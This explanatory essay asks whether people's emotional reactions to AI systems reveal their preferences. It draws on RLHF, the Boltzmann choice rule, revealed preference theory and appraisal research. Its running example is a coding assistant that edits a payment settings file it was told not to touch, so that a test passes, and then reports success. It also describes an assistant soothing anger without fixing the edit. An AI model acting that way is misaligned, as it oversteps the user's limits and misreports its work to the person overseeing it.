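# Expressed human emotion as evidence about preferences

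## What emotional expressions are and how AI systems learn what people want

People often react to AI systems with emotion. They swear at a chatbot that repeats a mistake, turn to it in distress, or thank it with a row of exclamation marks. Developers want their systems to act on what people want, and these reactions seem to provide information about that. Economics, psychology, philosophy and machine learning all bear on whether they do, and how much, but these fields use words such as "emotion" and "preference" differently.

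Suppose a developer asks a coding assistant, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a failing login test. She tells it not to touch the settings file for the live payment system. The assistant edits that file anyway, because the edit makes the test pass, and reports success. She replies in capitals that she told it not to touch the file, that the assistant is useless, and that it must never change anything again without asking her.

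The case is realistic. In *AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents by reviewing their runs, 12 of 32 reviews describe clumsy or risky operations, a category that includes forbidden file changes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. In the sessions with Anthropic's assistant Claude Code, users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts by correcting the assistant, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. These categories are based on what the user objected to, so a calm message can fall under any of them.

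### Three readings of an angry reply

The developer's anger may be a sign that she cares more about the file, and about being asked before it is edited, than the assistant's behaviour allowed for. If so, the assistant would restore the file, list anything else it changed, and ask before every later edit, as she demanded. If the company behind the assistant used the session for training, it would label editing without asking as bad and asking first as good, for this file and others.

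The anger may instead be a passing state. In that case, her original instruction still stands, so the assistant restores the file but does not immediately adopt the sweeping new rule. Someone who hands over a repair job probably does not want to approve forty edits one by one. The assistant carries on within the old limits and raises approvals later. The training label is then based on the instruction and what happened to the file, not on the capitals and insults.

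An assistant can also treat the anger as the thing to fix. It apologises at length, praises her patience and offers reassurance, and may or may not restore the file. Success now means that her next message is milder, so the apology is labelled good if she calms down, and the edit that angered her may not be labelled at all.

The first two readings can both be true of the same message. Her anger may be good evidence that the payment settings matter to her but poor evidence that she wants to approve every change to a comment.

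Claude Code is one example of how a company may label such a message. Developers who read its accidentally leaked source code found a filter that flags profanity, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating", according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*. The filter matches fixed patterns of text and appears to log that the user was negative. Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, told the magazine that the signal does not alter the model's replies and only tracks whether frustration rises or falls from one release to the next. Used this way, the signal measures the product rather than what any one user wants. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that a signal collected for one purpose can end up being used for others. The filter would also miss a polite message about the same broken instruction.

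### Emotion, feeling, mood and expression

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of emotion. In *What are emotions?*, Scherer (2005) mentions a review that had collected more than a hundred definitions by 1981. His own is useful because it separates the parts. He defines an emotion as a short episode that starts when someone evaluates an event as relevant to their major concerns. Five things then change together: the evaluation itself (the "appraisal"), the state of the body, the readiness to act, the outward expression and the conscious feeling. For example, the developer opens the changed file and judges that the assistant has ignored her. Her pulse rises, she is ready to end the session, she types in capitals, and she feels angry.

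Feeling is only the conscious part of emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives an unconscious fear of failing in life as an example of an emotion a person does not feel. But some researchers would use the word "emotion" only for conscious states, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports.

A mood is weaker and more diffuse than an emotion, may last for hours or days, and often has no apparent cause. Researchers dispute whether its duration or its lack of a definite object distinguishes it from an emotion. The object matters more for working out what a person wants. If a developer is angry about an edit, one can at least ask what was wrong with it. But a developer who was already gloomy may snap at the assistant over a misplaced comma, and her reaction is then poor evidence of how much she cares about the comma.

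Expression is what others can observe of an emotion, such as words, tone, face or gesture. In a coding session, it is mostly text. People can express emotions they do not feel. They smile to be sociable, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science also mentions disorders that make patients laugh or cry without feeling happy or sad. People can also feel emotions without showing them, as when a furious developer types only "please restore the file".

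Researchers broadly agree that all these states have valence in common, meaning how positive or negative a feeling or expression is. Valence is a coarse measure, because a system that records only valence can't tell rage at an assistant from despair over a deadline. Both are negative, but the two people need different things.

### Preference, value and welfare

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) stresses that a preference always involves a comparison, whereas words like "good" and "desired" can apply to one thing on its own. This makes it hard to infer preferences from emotions. The developer's fury shows that she objects to the edit, but not what she would have liked better. She might have preferred to be asked first, to get a different repair, or to have the test left failing.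 Anyone who infers a preference from her anger has to supply the alternative. She may even be furious about the edit and still prefer to keep it once she has read it.

Values are broader and last longer. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2022), whose theory lists ten basic values, describes them as desirable goals that hold across situations, serve as standards for judging actions and people, and have an order of importance for each person. A value does not determine every preference. The developer may value control over her own work and still prefer to let the assistant's edit stand when a release is due in an hour. Schwartz adds that values "become infused with feeling" when something activates them. That is a reason to look for a value behind a strong reaction, such as anger that seems out of proportion to a change in one file.

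Hausman and McPherson (2009) argue in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* that a person's welfare, or how well things go for them, is not the same as getting what they prefer. First, people do not always prefer what serves their own interests. If the developer gives up her evening to fix a colleague's bug, she gets what she prefers but may be no better off. Second, even when people try to serve their own interests, false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. If the developer orders the assistant to delete the old settings because she wrongly believes that a backup exists, deleting them satisfies her preference but harms her.

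### How a language model learns from preferences

A language model first learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further on human judgments. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is based on OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes the steps. People compare several answers to the same prompt and say which is better, or they may rate answers one at a time. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments by scoring an answer to a given prompt. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

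In the last step, the reward model scores behaviour in place of the people, and its scores reflect what they overlooked. Suppose raters compare an assistant that edits the payment settings and passes the test with one that stops to ask. If the raters see the test result but not the list of changed files, many will choose the first. The reward model will then give high scores to the behaviour that enraged the developer.

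Direct preference optimization is a variant that trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) covers a family of such methods. AI developers also use rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for a good answer. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preference judgments as the two dominant forms of feedback in areas where answers can't be checked automatically. All these methods start from judgments that someone set out to collect, whereas nobody requested the developer's outburst, though a company can train on that too.

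### The Boltzmann rule and what it counts as noise

Anyone who wants to turn choices into scores needs an assumption about how choices relate to wants. The most common one is the Boltzmann rule:

P(choice) ∝ exp(β × reward)

The reward measures how much the person wants an option, and β (beta), which is zero or greater, measures how reliably the person picks the better one. The probability that the person chooses an option is exp(β × reward) for that option divided by the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that the person chooses at random when β = 0 and gets closer to always choosing the best option as β grows towards infinity.

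With two options, A and B, and β set to 1, the rule becomes the formula that *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives for training reward models, the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = exp(reward of A) / [exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)]

Suppose the developer values an assistant that asks before editing one unit more than an assistant that edits silently. At β = 0 she chooses the first assistant 50% of the time, at β = 1 about 73% of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99% of the time. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same rule beyond comparisons, including to physically correcting a robot and switching it off.

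The rule treats every departure from the best choice as random error, or "noise", and β alone sets how much error there is. When β is above zero, small mistakes are more likely than large ones, and the best option remains the most likely choice. The same β covers errors caused by misreading, fatigue and anger left over from an earlier message.

There are good reasons to accept this simplification. Jeon and colleagues derive the rule from the modest assumption that people, on average, choose something close enough to the best option. And if errors are random, they average out over many comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that many human errors are systematic. For instance, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and answer differently when the same choice is worded differently.

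A systematic error in people's choices can reverse the preference a system infers from them. Suppose a company collects comparisons from users just after an assistant has broken an instruction, and these users, still angry, choose a worse repair over a sound one 80% of the time. The Boltzmann rule can reproduce that figure only if the worse repair has the higher reward, by ln 4 / β, which is about 1.4 units when β is 1. Lowering β to 0.5, on the assumption that angry people choose less reliably, doubles the gap to about 2.8 units, still in favour of the worse repair. No positive β reverses it. To recover what these users want, the company has to add an assumption to the rule about how anger affects their choices.

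### The question in terms of probability

Should a person's emotional expression change the probabilities an AI system assigns to what that person wants, and if so, by how much? What should the system then do?

The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the expression is under one hypothesis than under another. The new odds are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 that the developer meant her instruction as a firm rule rather than a casual remark, and that breaking such an instruction enrages 60% of users who mean it as a firm rule and 10% of users who mean it as a casual remark. The ratio is 6, so her fury raises the odds to 24 to 1, and the probability of a firm rule goes from 80% to 96%. The same fury may not help answer a different question. If users who want an edit undone and users who would keep it but wanted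 a say are equally likely to become furious, the ratio is 1 and the odds between those two possibilities don't change.

The words of her message alone establish that the assistant broke an instruction, so a fair test of what the anger adds would compare her message with a calm one that has the same content. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) builds simulated users from recorded coding sessions and keeps content largely separate from tone. One part of its user model holds what the user wanted, the criteria for satisfying it and the conditions under which it came up. For example, a simulated user who objects to premature changes does so only if the new agent makes one. Another part holds the user's style, including punctuation and formality, and capitals and exclamation marks would mostly fall under it. Whether this separation loses information depends on whether angry users want different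 things from calm users who write the same words.

The right action depends on how harmful each possible mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. Wrongly restoring a file usually does little harm and is easy to reverse, but a wrong setting in a live payment system may be harmful and hard to undo. A 10% chance that the developer wants to approve changes involving payments could therefore justify asking about those changes, while a 60% chance that she wants to approve everything might still not justify interrupting her forty times. Assistants seldom ask. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to seek clarification in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it or pushed back on half of their prompts. If the assistant asked whether to put the file back or keep the change, the developer could say which she prefers, which her anger alone did not show.

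## Preference: what choices alone do not show

Suppose the assistant does ask, and the developer tells it to put the old settings back. Economists in one influential tradition would look only at that choice and ignore the capitals and insults that came before it. A preference inferred only from a person's choices is called a revealed preference.

Revealed preference theory reverses an older order of explanation, as *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains. In the classical models, people have preferences, perhaps for whatever gives them more pleasure, and those preferences explain their choices. Revealed preference theory starts from the choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal way of representing them. It requires only that the developer choose consistently. If she picks the old settings over the edit today, she should not pick the edit tomorrow when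 both are available and nothing else has changed. The appeal, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, is that when choices obey certain axioms, theorems guarantee that a single numerical scale can represent them. An observer can then learn what a person wants, and how much, without asking what goes on in her head.

### The case for ignoring feelings

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, gave this view its strongest defence. Caplin and Dean, in *Economic Insights from “Neuroeconomic” Data*, find two arguments in it. One is that economists designed their models only to explain choices, so other evidence can neither confirm nor refute them. A person's risk aversion, for example, is a fact about which gambles she accepts, and no medical examination could measure it. The other is that if two theories predict different choices, choices can test them, and if they predict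 the same choices, an economist has no reason to care which is right.

Suppose one theory is that the developer is angry about the payment file, and another is that she is angry about not being asked. The theories might make different predictions about whether she will now turn on a setting that requires her approval for every edit. If so, the company can check whether she turns it on and ignore her anger. If the theories predict the same thing about everything she will ever choose, the difference between them doesn't matter.

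The argument has some force, because approving forty edits takes an afternoon and typing in capitals takes no extra effort. But the assistant has to decide what to do with the next file before she has made the choices that would settle the matter. Caplin and Dean accept the critique as a "litmus test" and still see a role for other data in understanding decisions. Her anger would pass that test if it improved predictions of her later choices. But prediction may not be enough for an assistant that is meant to serve her. If she approves every edit without reading it, perfectly predicting her clicks will not show whether she wants the edits.

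### Belief, duty and error

Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, argued that the notion of revealed preference is unclear and that economists should abandon it. He thought its defenders were right to want economics to be testable but wrong to ban mention of mental states for that reason. Choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In one of his examples, Romeo kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, so his choice does not show that he prefers death to life with her. Game theory adds a further difficulty because it requires players' rankings of outcomes that none of them can choose directly, since each outcome also depends on what the others do.

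A defender of revealed preference theory can try to infer beliefs from choices as well, such as the bets a person accepts, but the theorems that allow this assume that the person's choices are consistent. The debate is still open. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against a recent revival of the theory and sets out two standard objections, one from belief and one from causality. The objection from causality is that preferences are supposed to cause choices, and a pattern in those choices cannot cause them.

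In his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", the economist Amartya Sen wrote that economists expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent her welfare, summarise what she thinks should be done and describe what she does. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). For example, the developer might accept a colleague's clumsy repair because she promised to leave the job to him, though she neither likes the repair nor benefits from it. Sen calls such behaviour commitment. In *Why exactly is commitment important for rationality*, he adds that people can follow rules that go beyond their own goals, even when those goals include the good of others.

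*Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) describes Sen's proposal to account for this with a ranking of rankings. The developer may click through approvals because she ranks speed above care, yet think it would be better if she ranked care above speed, and her clicks would show only the ranking she acts on.

Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that people may also act against their values because their circumstances leave them little choice, and that preferences can adapt to what is available. A developer may keep using an assistant she dislikes because her company pays for no other. Li also cites a study in which about half the participants made choices inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

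A person's emotional reaction can be evidence of a preference that their choice does not show. Suppose a developer deletes her old settings because she wrongly believes there is a backup. If she swears when she finds none, her swearing is a reason to think the deletion was a mistake. But to draw that conclusion, an observer must already assume that people swear at outcomes they dislike.

### Why any behaviour fits opposite preferences

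In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong proved that behaviour reveals little about preferences without such assumptions. They model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function, R, scores how much she wants each thing. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce her policy, p(R), which is what she would do in every situation. They assume the observer already knows this policy perfectly, so watching her for longer would not help.

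Now define a reversed planner, −p, which treats every reward as its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). If this planner is given the reversed reward, the minus signs cancel:

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R)

Suppose a reward function R gives the developer's old settings +1 and the edit −1, and her decision rule p picks whatever scores higher. She restores the old settings. Under −R, the old settings score −1 and the edit +1, but −p picks whatever scores lower, so she still restores the old settings. Someone who competently pursues what they want therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and always picks what they don't want.

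The Boltzmann rule has the same symmetry. If β and the reward both change sign, β × reward stays the same, and so does every predicted choice. The rule excludes the backwards reading only because its users assume that β is zero or greater, which no record of choices could establish.

Other pairs fit her behaviour too, including some in which she has no real preferences or makes no mistakes:

| Planner | Reward | What the developer wants |
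|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, p | R | The old settings, though she sometimes makes mistakes |
| Reversed planner, −p | −R | The edit, though she reliably works against herself |
| Planner that ignores the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Planner that takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Everything she does, including her typos |

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds little more than two minus signs to the program, so the reversed pair is about as simple as the original. The last two pairs in the table are probably simpler than the ordinary one, because any pair that fits must contain enough information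 to produce the policy, and these contain almost nothing else. A sensible account of the developer must also specify how strong each of her biases is and when it operates. For instance, seeing an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Some steps are more secure than others. The minus signs cancel exactly. The claims about simplicity require a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language that writes the true pair as a single character. Mindermann and Armstrong only conjecture that a sensible account is more complex than the odd ones, and their arguments for this are qualitative. One is that people disagree about which choices are rational, and even change their own minds, so a sensible account has to contain many judgments that behaviour does not determine.

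People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which cannot be derived from behaviour, about which parts of behaviour show what a person wants and which are mistakes.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and mental effort. Habits, for example, save the effort of planning. A system that assumes this can learn from failed plans, and it gives more weight to decisions that people make after longer thought. It would trust a setting that the developer changes the next morning more than a demand she typed in ten seconds. The assumption may get round the theorem because it rules out people working hard to achieve the opposite of what they want. But Mindermann and Armstrong consider related ideas extremely difficult to apply in practice.

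The theorem also applies to emotional expressions, because typing in capitals is behaviour too. On the reversed reading, the developer who seems furious is delighted with the edit and expresses it very badly. To learn from her fury, a system needs an assumption that connects expressions with wants.

### Regret and the sword

Armstrong proposed such a connection in *Normative assumptions*, a blog post about regret. People often feel and express regret when things turn out differently from what they wanted. He suggested assuming that these feelings and expressions carry true information about the reward.

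In his example, someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and then says either that they are happy with the gift or that they are unhappy. Four numbers describe the reward:

- a: how much more the person values the sword than the phone
- b: how much they gain from saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whatever the gift
- c: the extra gain from saying "happy" after getting the sword
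- d: the extra gain from saying "happy" after getting the phone

The person says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the phone. If they are fully rational, saying "happy" must not reduce their reward after the sword, so b + c ≥ 0, and must not increase it after the phone, so b + d ≤ 0. If they are fully anti-rational, both inequalities reverse. The behaviour gives no information about a in either case, because chance determined the gift and the theory treats the words only as actions with their own rewards.

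The regret assumption fills this gap. Since the person regrets the phone, a must be at least zero, so they value the sword at least as much. But the assumption does not rule out an anti-rational person. An example is someone with a = 1, b = 0, c = −1 and d = 1. This person wants the sword, and also wants to hide it by complaining about the sword and praising the phone. Being anti-rational, they do the reverse and reveal their real preference. Their regret therefore shows which gift they want, but not whether they are being honest or trying to lie and failing.

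Armstrong then lets the person influence which gift arrives. Someone who later says they wanted the sword looks rational if they tried to get it and anti-rational if they avoided it. They might still be rational about getting gifts and anti-rational about discussing them, but a planner with that split is more complex, so a preference for simpler explanations can now help, especially over many repetitions. If the person's efforts keep matching their stated regrets, they are most likely rational.

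People don't believe every expression of regret. The person may be thanking a formal but beloved relative for the phone, or talking about a different gift. Any realistic version of the assumption must therefore specify when regret counts, and the more complicated that specification becomes, the less can be settled by appealing to simplicity. Armstrong suggests asking people which regrets are likely to be genuine, but a system would then have to assume that their answers are true. He also warns that a system will merely minimise regret unless this assumption is balanced with others.

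A reader of the post raised the case of a person who regrets every choice. Such regret is no evidence of what the person prefers, because it would appear whichever option they had taken. A system that treats all regret as true would infer a ≥ 0 from regret about the phone and a ≤ 0 from regret about the sword. It would then conclude that a = 0 and the person does not care, even though they may care a great deal. A company that knew how often this person expressed regret could discount it, but it would need many observations of the same person.

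What someone regrets also matters. In a second post with the same main title, *Normative assumptions* (2017), Armstrong separates regret about an outcome from regret about one's own action, as in "Why didn't I stop to think?" The first is evidence about the reward, and the second suggests a faulty planner. If the developer writes that she should never have left the assistant unattended, she is describing her own mistake. A user who regrets following an assistant's advice may have wanted the same thing all along and only trusted the wrong source. Anger at the assistant is different because it concerns what someone else did and may include a moral complaint, so an assumption about regret does not automatically extend to it.

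### When an emotional influence counts as a bias

In the same post, Armstrong asks why people call some influences on choice biases and others reasons. In the classic anchoring experiment, people who hear a low, irrelevant number offer less for a product than people who hear a high one. Almost everyone regards this as a bias. He imagines a variant in which the seller insults or compliments the buyer instead, and bets that some people would pay more after a compliment. In another variant, participants also learn that the whole exchange, including what they decide to pay, will be broadcast to the world.

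The behaviour could be the same in all three cases: something other than the product changes the price a person will pay. He calls the effect of the number a bias and the reaction to the public insult perfectly rational, and he places the private insult in between. Even without being run, the experiment shows that this classification depends on a view of what should matter to people. People accept that someone prefers cereal in the morning and curry at lunch because they think the time of day is a good reason to eat differently. Self-respect and reputation may also be good reasons to pay less for a product, whereas a random number is not a good reason to pay more.

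Suppose the developer cancels her subscription after the assistant replies to her complaint in a condescending tone. A system that treats the tone as irrelevant will infer that emotion distorted her judgment of a useful product, while one that treats respect as part of what she is paying for will infer that she chose sensibly. Armstrong concedes that different people and cultures would disagree about when emotion distorts a choice.

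### Do people choose what they expect to make them happy?

Feelings could stand in for preferences if people always chose what they expected to feel best. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people do this. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. Each group saw a selection from 13 scenarios, each with two options. One scenario offered a job paying $80,000 with about 7.5 hours of sleep a night or a job paying $140,000 with about 6. Most participants said which option they would choose and which they thought would make them happier or more satisfied with life, while others answered only one of these questions.

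The two answers matched 83% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. Among the Denver patients who answered both questions about the jobs, 12% expected to be happier with more sleep but chose the money, and only 1% did the opposite. When students chose between an apple and an orange, a question included as a check, only 5% of answers conflicted. When they chose between following an interest and pursuing a practical career, 35% expected to be happier following the interest but chose the career.

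Benjamin and colleagues also asked students how each option would affect eleven other aspects of life. Expected happiness alone explained 38% of the variation in choices within scenarios, the other eleven aspects together explained 21%, and all twelve explained 41%. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor, followed by a sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status.

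Some of the conflict may come from the survey itself. The proportions favouring an option differed between the two questions by an average of 10.8 percentage points when the same people answered both, compared with 7.4 when different people answered each. But random error that stays the same from one scenario to the next cannot explain the pattern. The other aspects also still mattered after a correction based on 230 students who took the survey twice.

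The mismatches can be read in two ways, which correspond to two planner-reward pairs. People may want only happiness and choose badly, or they may choose well and also want purpose, control and status. Of the students asked, only 7% said that any such mismatches were mistakes, and 23% thought they would regret them. Anyone who trusts these answers will mostly favour the second reading, but that trust is a normative assumption. The survey also offers some support for Sen, because in 28% of cases the option participants expected to choose differed from the one they would want themselves to choose.

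For an assistant, 83% is an optimistic figure. The participants compared two clearly described options and predicted how they would feel about each, whereas an angry developer has reacted to only one. Their choices were also hypothetical. Agreement was weakest in the scenarios that Benjamin and colleagues modelled on students' important decisions, where a wrong guess would do the most harm.

### What an outburst would show

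The survey is consistent with the view that feelings are one source of evidence about preferences, to be combined with choices, instructions and later explanations. On this view, the developer's outburst raises the odds that she meant her instruction as a firm rule, as in the earlier calculation. The view makes few claims about the mind, but it requires a separate account of which feelings to trust.

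Sennesh and Ramstead (2025) go further in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*. They argue that affect, the sense of things as pleasant or unpleasant, is the core process by which the brain evaluates anything, and that AI systems should model how it arises from the state of the body. In their model, an animal moves through a landscape of bodily needs, and its reward at any moment is the slope in the direction it is moving, so things feel good when they are getting better. Their account might supply the assumption that Mindermann and Armstrong found missing.

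On this view, the developer's outburst would show that her situation had just become sharply worse by her own most basic standard, which would make it closer to a direct reading of value than any choice she makes. But a slope measures change, so she may be furious about a sudden setback and still prefer her present position to every alternative. Beliefs also remain a problem, because a racing heart can feel like attraction or exertion depending on what a person believes, as Sennesh and Ramstead note. Their model so far covers only a roundworm, which they chose because it barely learns to link events across time. Humans learn such links constantly, and Sennesh and Ramstead acknowledge that a human version would need far more.

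The students who chose the career over the interest do not refute this view, because its defenders can say that ambition is also a feeling. But that reply makes "feeling" cover much more than the happiness people report or the anger in what they type, which weakens the case for reading values directly from expressions.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a preference to be a ranking without the reasons for it, which people construct from their values in three steps. People first evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty or helpfulness, then try to weigh the results against each other, and finally decide. The weighing is not always possible. For example, someone who must choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may be unable to rank the two.

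An outburst would then be evidence mainly about the first step. It would show that the edit fell far short of at least one of the developer's standards, perhaps control over her own work, or honesty, since the assistant had reported success, but not how she weighs that standard against speed. Keeping the edit to meet a deadline would therefore not necessarily be a mistake.

This is the most useful of the three positions for an assistant, because it explains how the developer's anger can inform later decisions that have nothing to do with payment settings. It is also harder to apply, because someone has to work out which standard the edit violated, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about people's values. They suggest that language models could help, because the models have learned from human writing how people use words such as "honest" and "helpful".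 The developer's demand that the assistant ask first points to control much more clearly than her use of capitals does.

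## Evidence: inferring what someone wants from how they react

An assistant can learn from the developer's anger only if it has some idea of what makes people angry. According to appraisal theory, the main psychological account, emotions arise from how a person evaluates an event, so the same event can produce different emotions in different people. Yeo and Jaidka (2025), in *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal*, list three judgments that tend to produce anger: the event obstructs the person's goals, someone else is responsible for it, and it is unfair.

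If one of these judgments changes, the emotion should change too. If the developer blames her own vague instruction, she will probably feel regret. If she thinks nobody could have prevented the edit, she is more likely to feel disappointment. If the company retired that payment system last week, she may feel nothing. Appraisal theories disagree about which judgments matter, but as Wu, Baker and colleagues (2017) note in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, they all assume that a person's beliefs and desires affect the evaluation. An observer can therefore try to infer those beliefs and desires from the emotion.

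### From emotions back to wants

De Melo, Carnevale and colleagues (2014), in *Reading People's Minds from Emotion Expressions in Interdependent Decision Making*, call this reverse appraisal. Appraisal starts from an event and a mental state and produces an emotion. Reverse appraisal starts from the event and the emotion and infers the mental state. In terms of probability:

P(beliefs, desires | expression, outcome) ∝ P(expression | beliefs, desires, outcome) × P(beliefs, desires)

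The first term on the right is the probability that someone with those beliefs and desires would react to the outcome this way. The second is how probable those beliefs and desires were before the reaction.

Observers see expressions rather than emotions, so Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, divide the first term into two steps and add up the results for every possible emotion:

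P(expression | beliefs, desires, outcome) = Σ P(expression | emotion) × P(emotion | beliefs, desires, outcome)

Typing in capitals can be weak evidence of a strong preference, because some people do it when they are barely annoyed and others get truly angry about small things.

Suppose the assistant wants to know whether the developer cares strongly about files she did not ask it to change, and not just about the payment settings. All the numbers here are invented. Before she replies, the probability that she cares strongly is 0.4. Developers who care strongly react to an unrequested edit with anger 60% of the time, and the others do so 20% of the time. After her outburst, the probability is:

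(0.4 × 0.6) / (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.36 ≈ 0.67

Now suppose the assistant knows that she is having a terrible day. Almost anything might set her off, so the probabilities of anger become 0.7 and 0.5, and the same outburst tells the assistant much less:

| Assumption | Anger if she cares strongly | Anger if she does not | Likelihood ratio | Probability that she cares strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
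| Ordinary day | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Terrible day | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.48 |
| Anger is noise | Same as if she does not | Same as if she does | 1 | 0.40 |

Saying that anger is noise is a strong claim, because it implies that people who care about their files and people who don't are equally likely to get angry when an assistant changes those files. If someone is having a bad day, their anger is weaker evidence of what they want, but it usually isn't worthless.

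If the assistant does not know what kind of day she is having, it can estimate that too. Suppose 30% of developers are having a terrible day, regardless of how they feel about their files. Her anger then raises the probability that she cares strongly from 0.40 to 0.59, and the probability that she is having a terrible day from 0.30 to 0.41.

Calm is also evidence. On an ordinary day, 40% of the developers who care strongly stay calm, compared with 80% of the others, so a calm reply lowers the probability that a developer cares strongly from 0.40 to 0.25. An assistant that learned from anger but ignored calm would estimate that about half of its users care strongly, when the true figure is 40%.

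The formula still needs a normative assumption, as Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem implies. The assumption here is that people get angry when they don't get what they want. The probabilities only represent how strong that tendency is.

### How observers read a reaction

Wu and colleagues tested whether people reason in this way. In their first scenario, Grace learns that a plane has crashed on a route her coworker John often flies. She wants John either to live or to die, and believes either that he was on that plane or that he was on a safe one. Participants learned whether John survived, saw a picture of Grace's face, and rated how plausible each of the four combinations of belief and desire was. About 50 to 60 people took part in each version.

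When participants saw only Grace's reaction to the final news, they could tell what she wanted but usually not what she had believed. In the second experiment, they also saw her reaction to what she expected to happen, and they identified both the belief and the desire in all eight conditions. If her face changed from happy to sad, for example, they concluded that her belief had been false. *Inferring Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Reactions to Anticipated and Observed Events* (Wu and Schulz, 2017) found a similar gap in 122 children with an average age of five. When a character's expression stayed positive or negative, the children inferred what the character wanted but did not consistently infer what the character believed.

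In the last two experiments, Grace causes the outcome by putting a white powder in John's coffee, which she believes is either sugar or poison. When her action made sense, as when she wanted John to live and thought the powder was sugar, participants could identify her belief from a single reaction. When it didn't, as when she wanted him to live but thought the powder was poison, they still identified her desire but wrongly chose the belief that would explain her action. Seeing both of her reactions corrected this mistake in only one of four such conditions. Wu and colleagues warn that observers may make the same mistake about people who act under coercion, addiction or compulsion.

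To see whether these judgments followed the formula, Wu and colleagues asked other participants for the probabilities on its right-hand side. The resulting predictions correlated with the judgments at 0.95 or higher in every main experiment. When they left out the emotional reactions, the correlations fell to between 0.09 and 0.53. An alternative model that learned direct associations between visible cues and mental states reached only 0.58 on conditions it was not trained on, compared with 0.96 for the Bayesian model.

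The developer's assistant may be able to do what participants did in the second experiment. If she wrote "great" when it reported that the test passed, then became furious when she opened the list of changed files, she probably believed it had left the payment settings alone. If she was already irritated at the first message, she may be angry about something else. The powder experiments suggest a likely mistake. If she had clicked "approve" on the edit before getting angry, an observer would tend to assume that she misunderstood what she was approving. That assumption is often right, but she may have known exactly what the edit did and approved it because her manager was waiting.

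### Reading goals and blame

De Melo and colleagues studied the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which people have a practical reason to read each other's goals. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. In the first experiment, 40 people played 25 rounds against a virtual character called Ethan, who always defected in the first round and then copied the participant's previous move.

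The two versions of Ethan differed only in their facial expressions. One smiled when both players cooperated and showed regret after exploiting the participant, while the other swapped these expressions. Participants cooperated in 45% of rounds with the first version and 24% with the second. A smile had opposite effects depending on what had just happened, so participants cannot simply have been responding to a friendly face.

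In later experiments, de Melo and colleagues found that written appraisals, such as "I do not like this outcome and I blame myself for it", affected people's decisions in the same way as the matching faces. Further tests supported the idea that people first infer how the other player sees the outcome, then use that to infer what the player intends. This is encouraging for assistants that see only text, because a user can type an appraisal.

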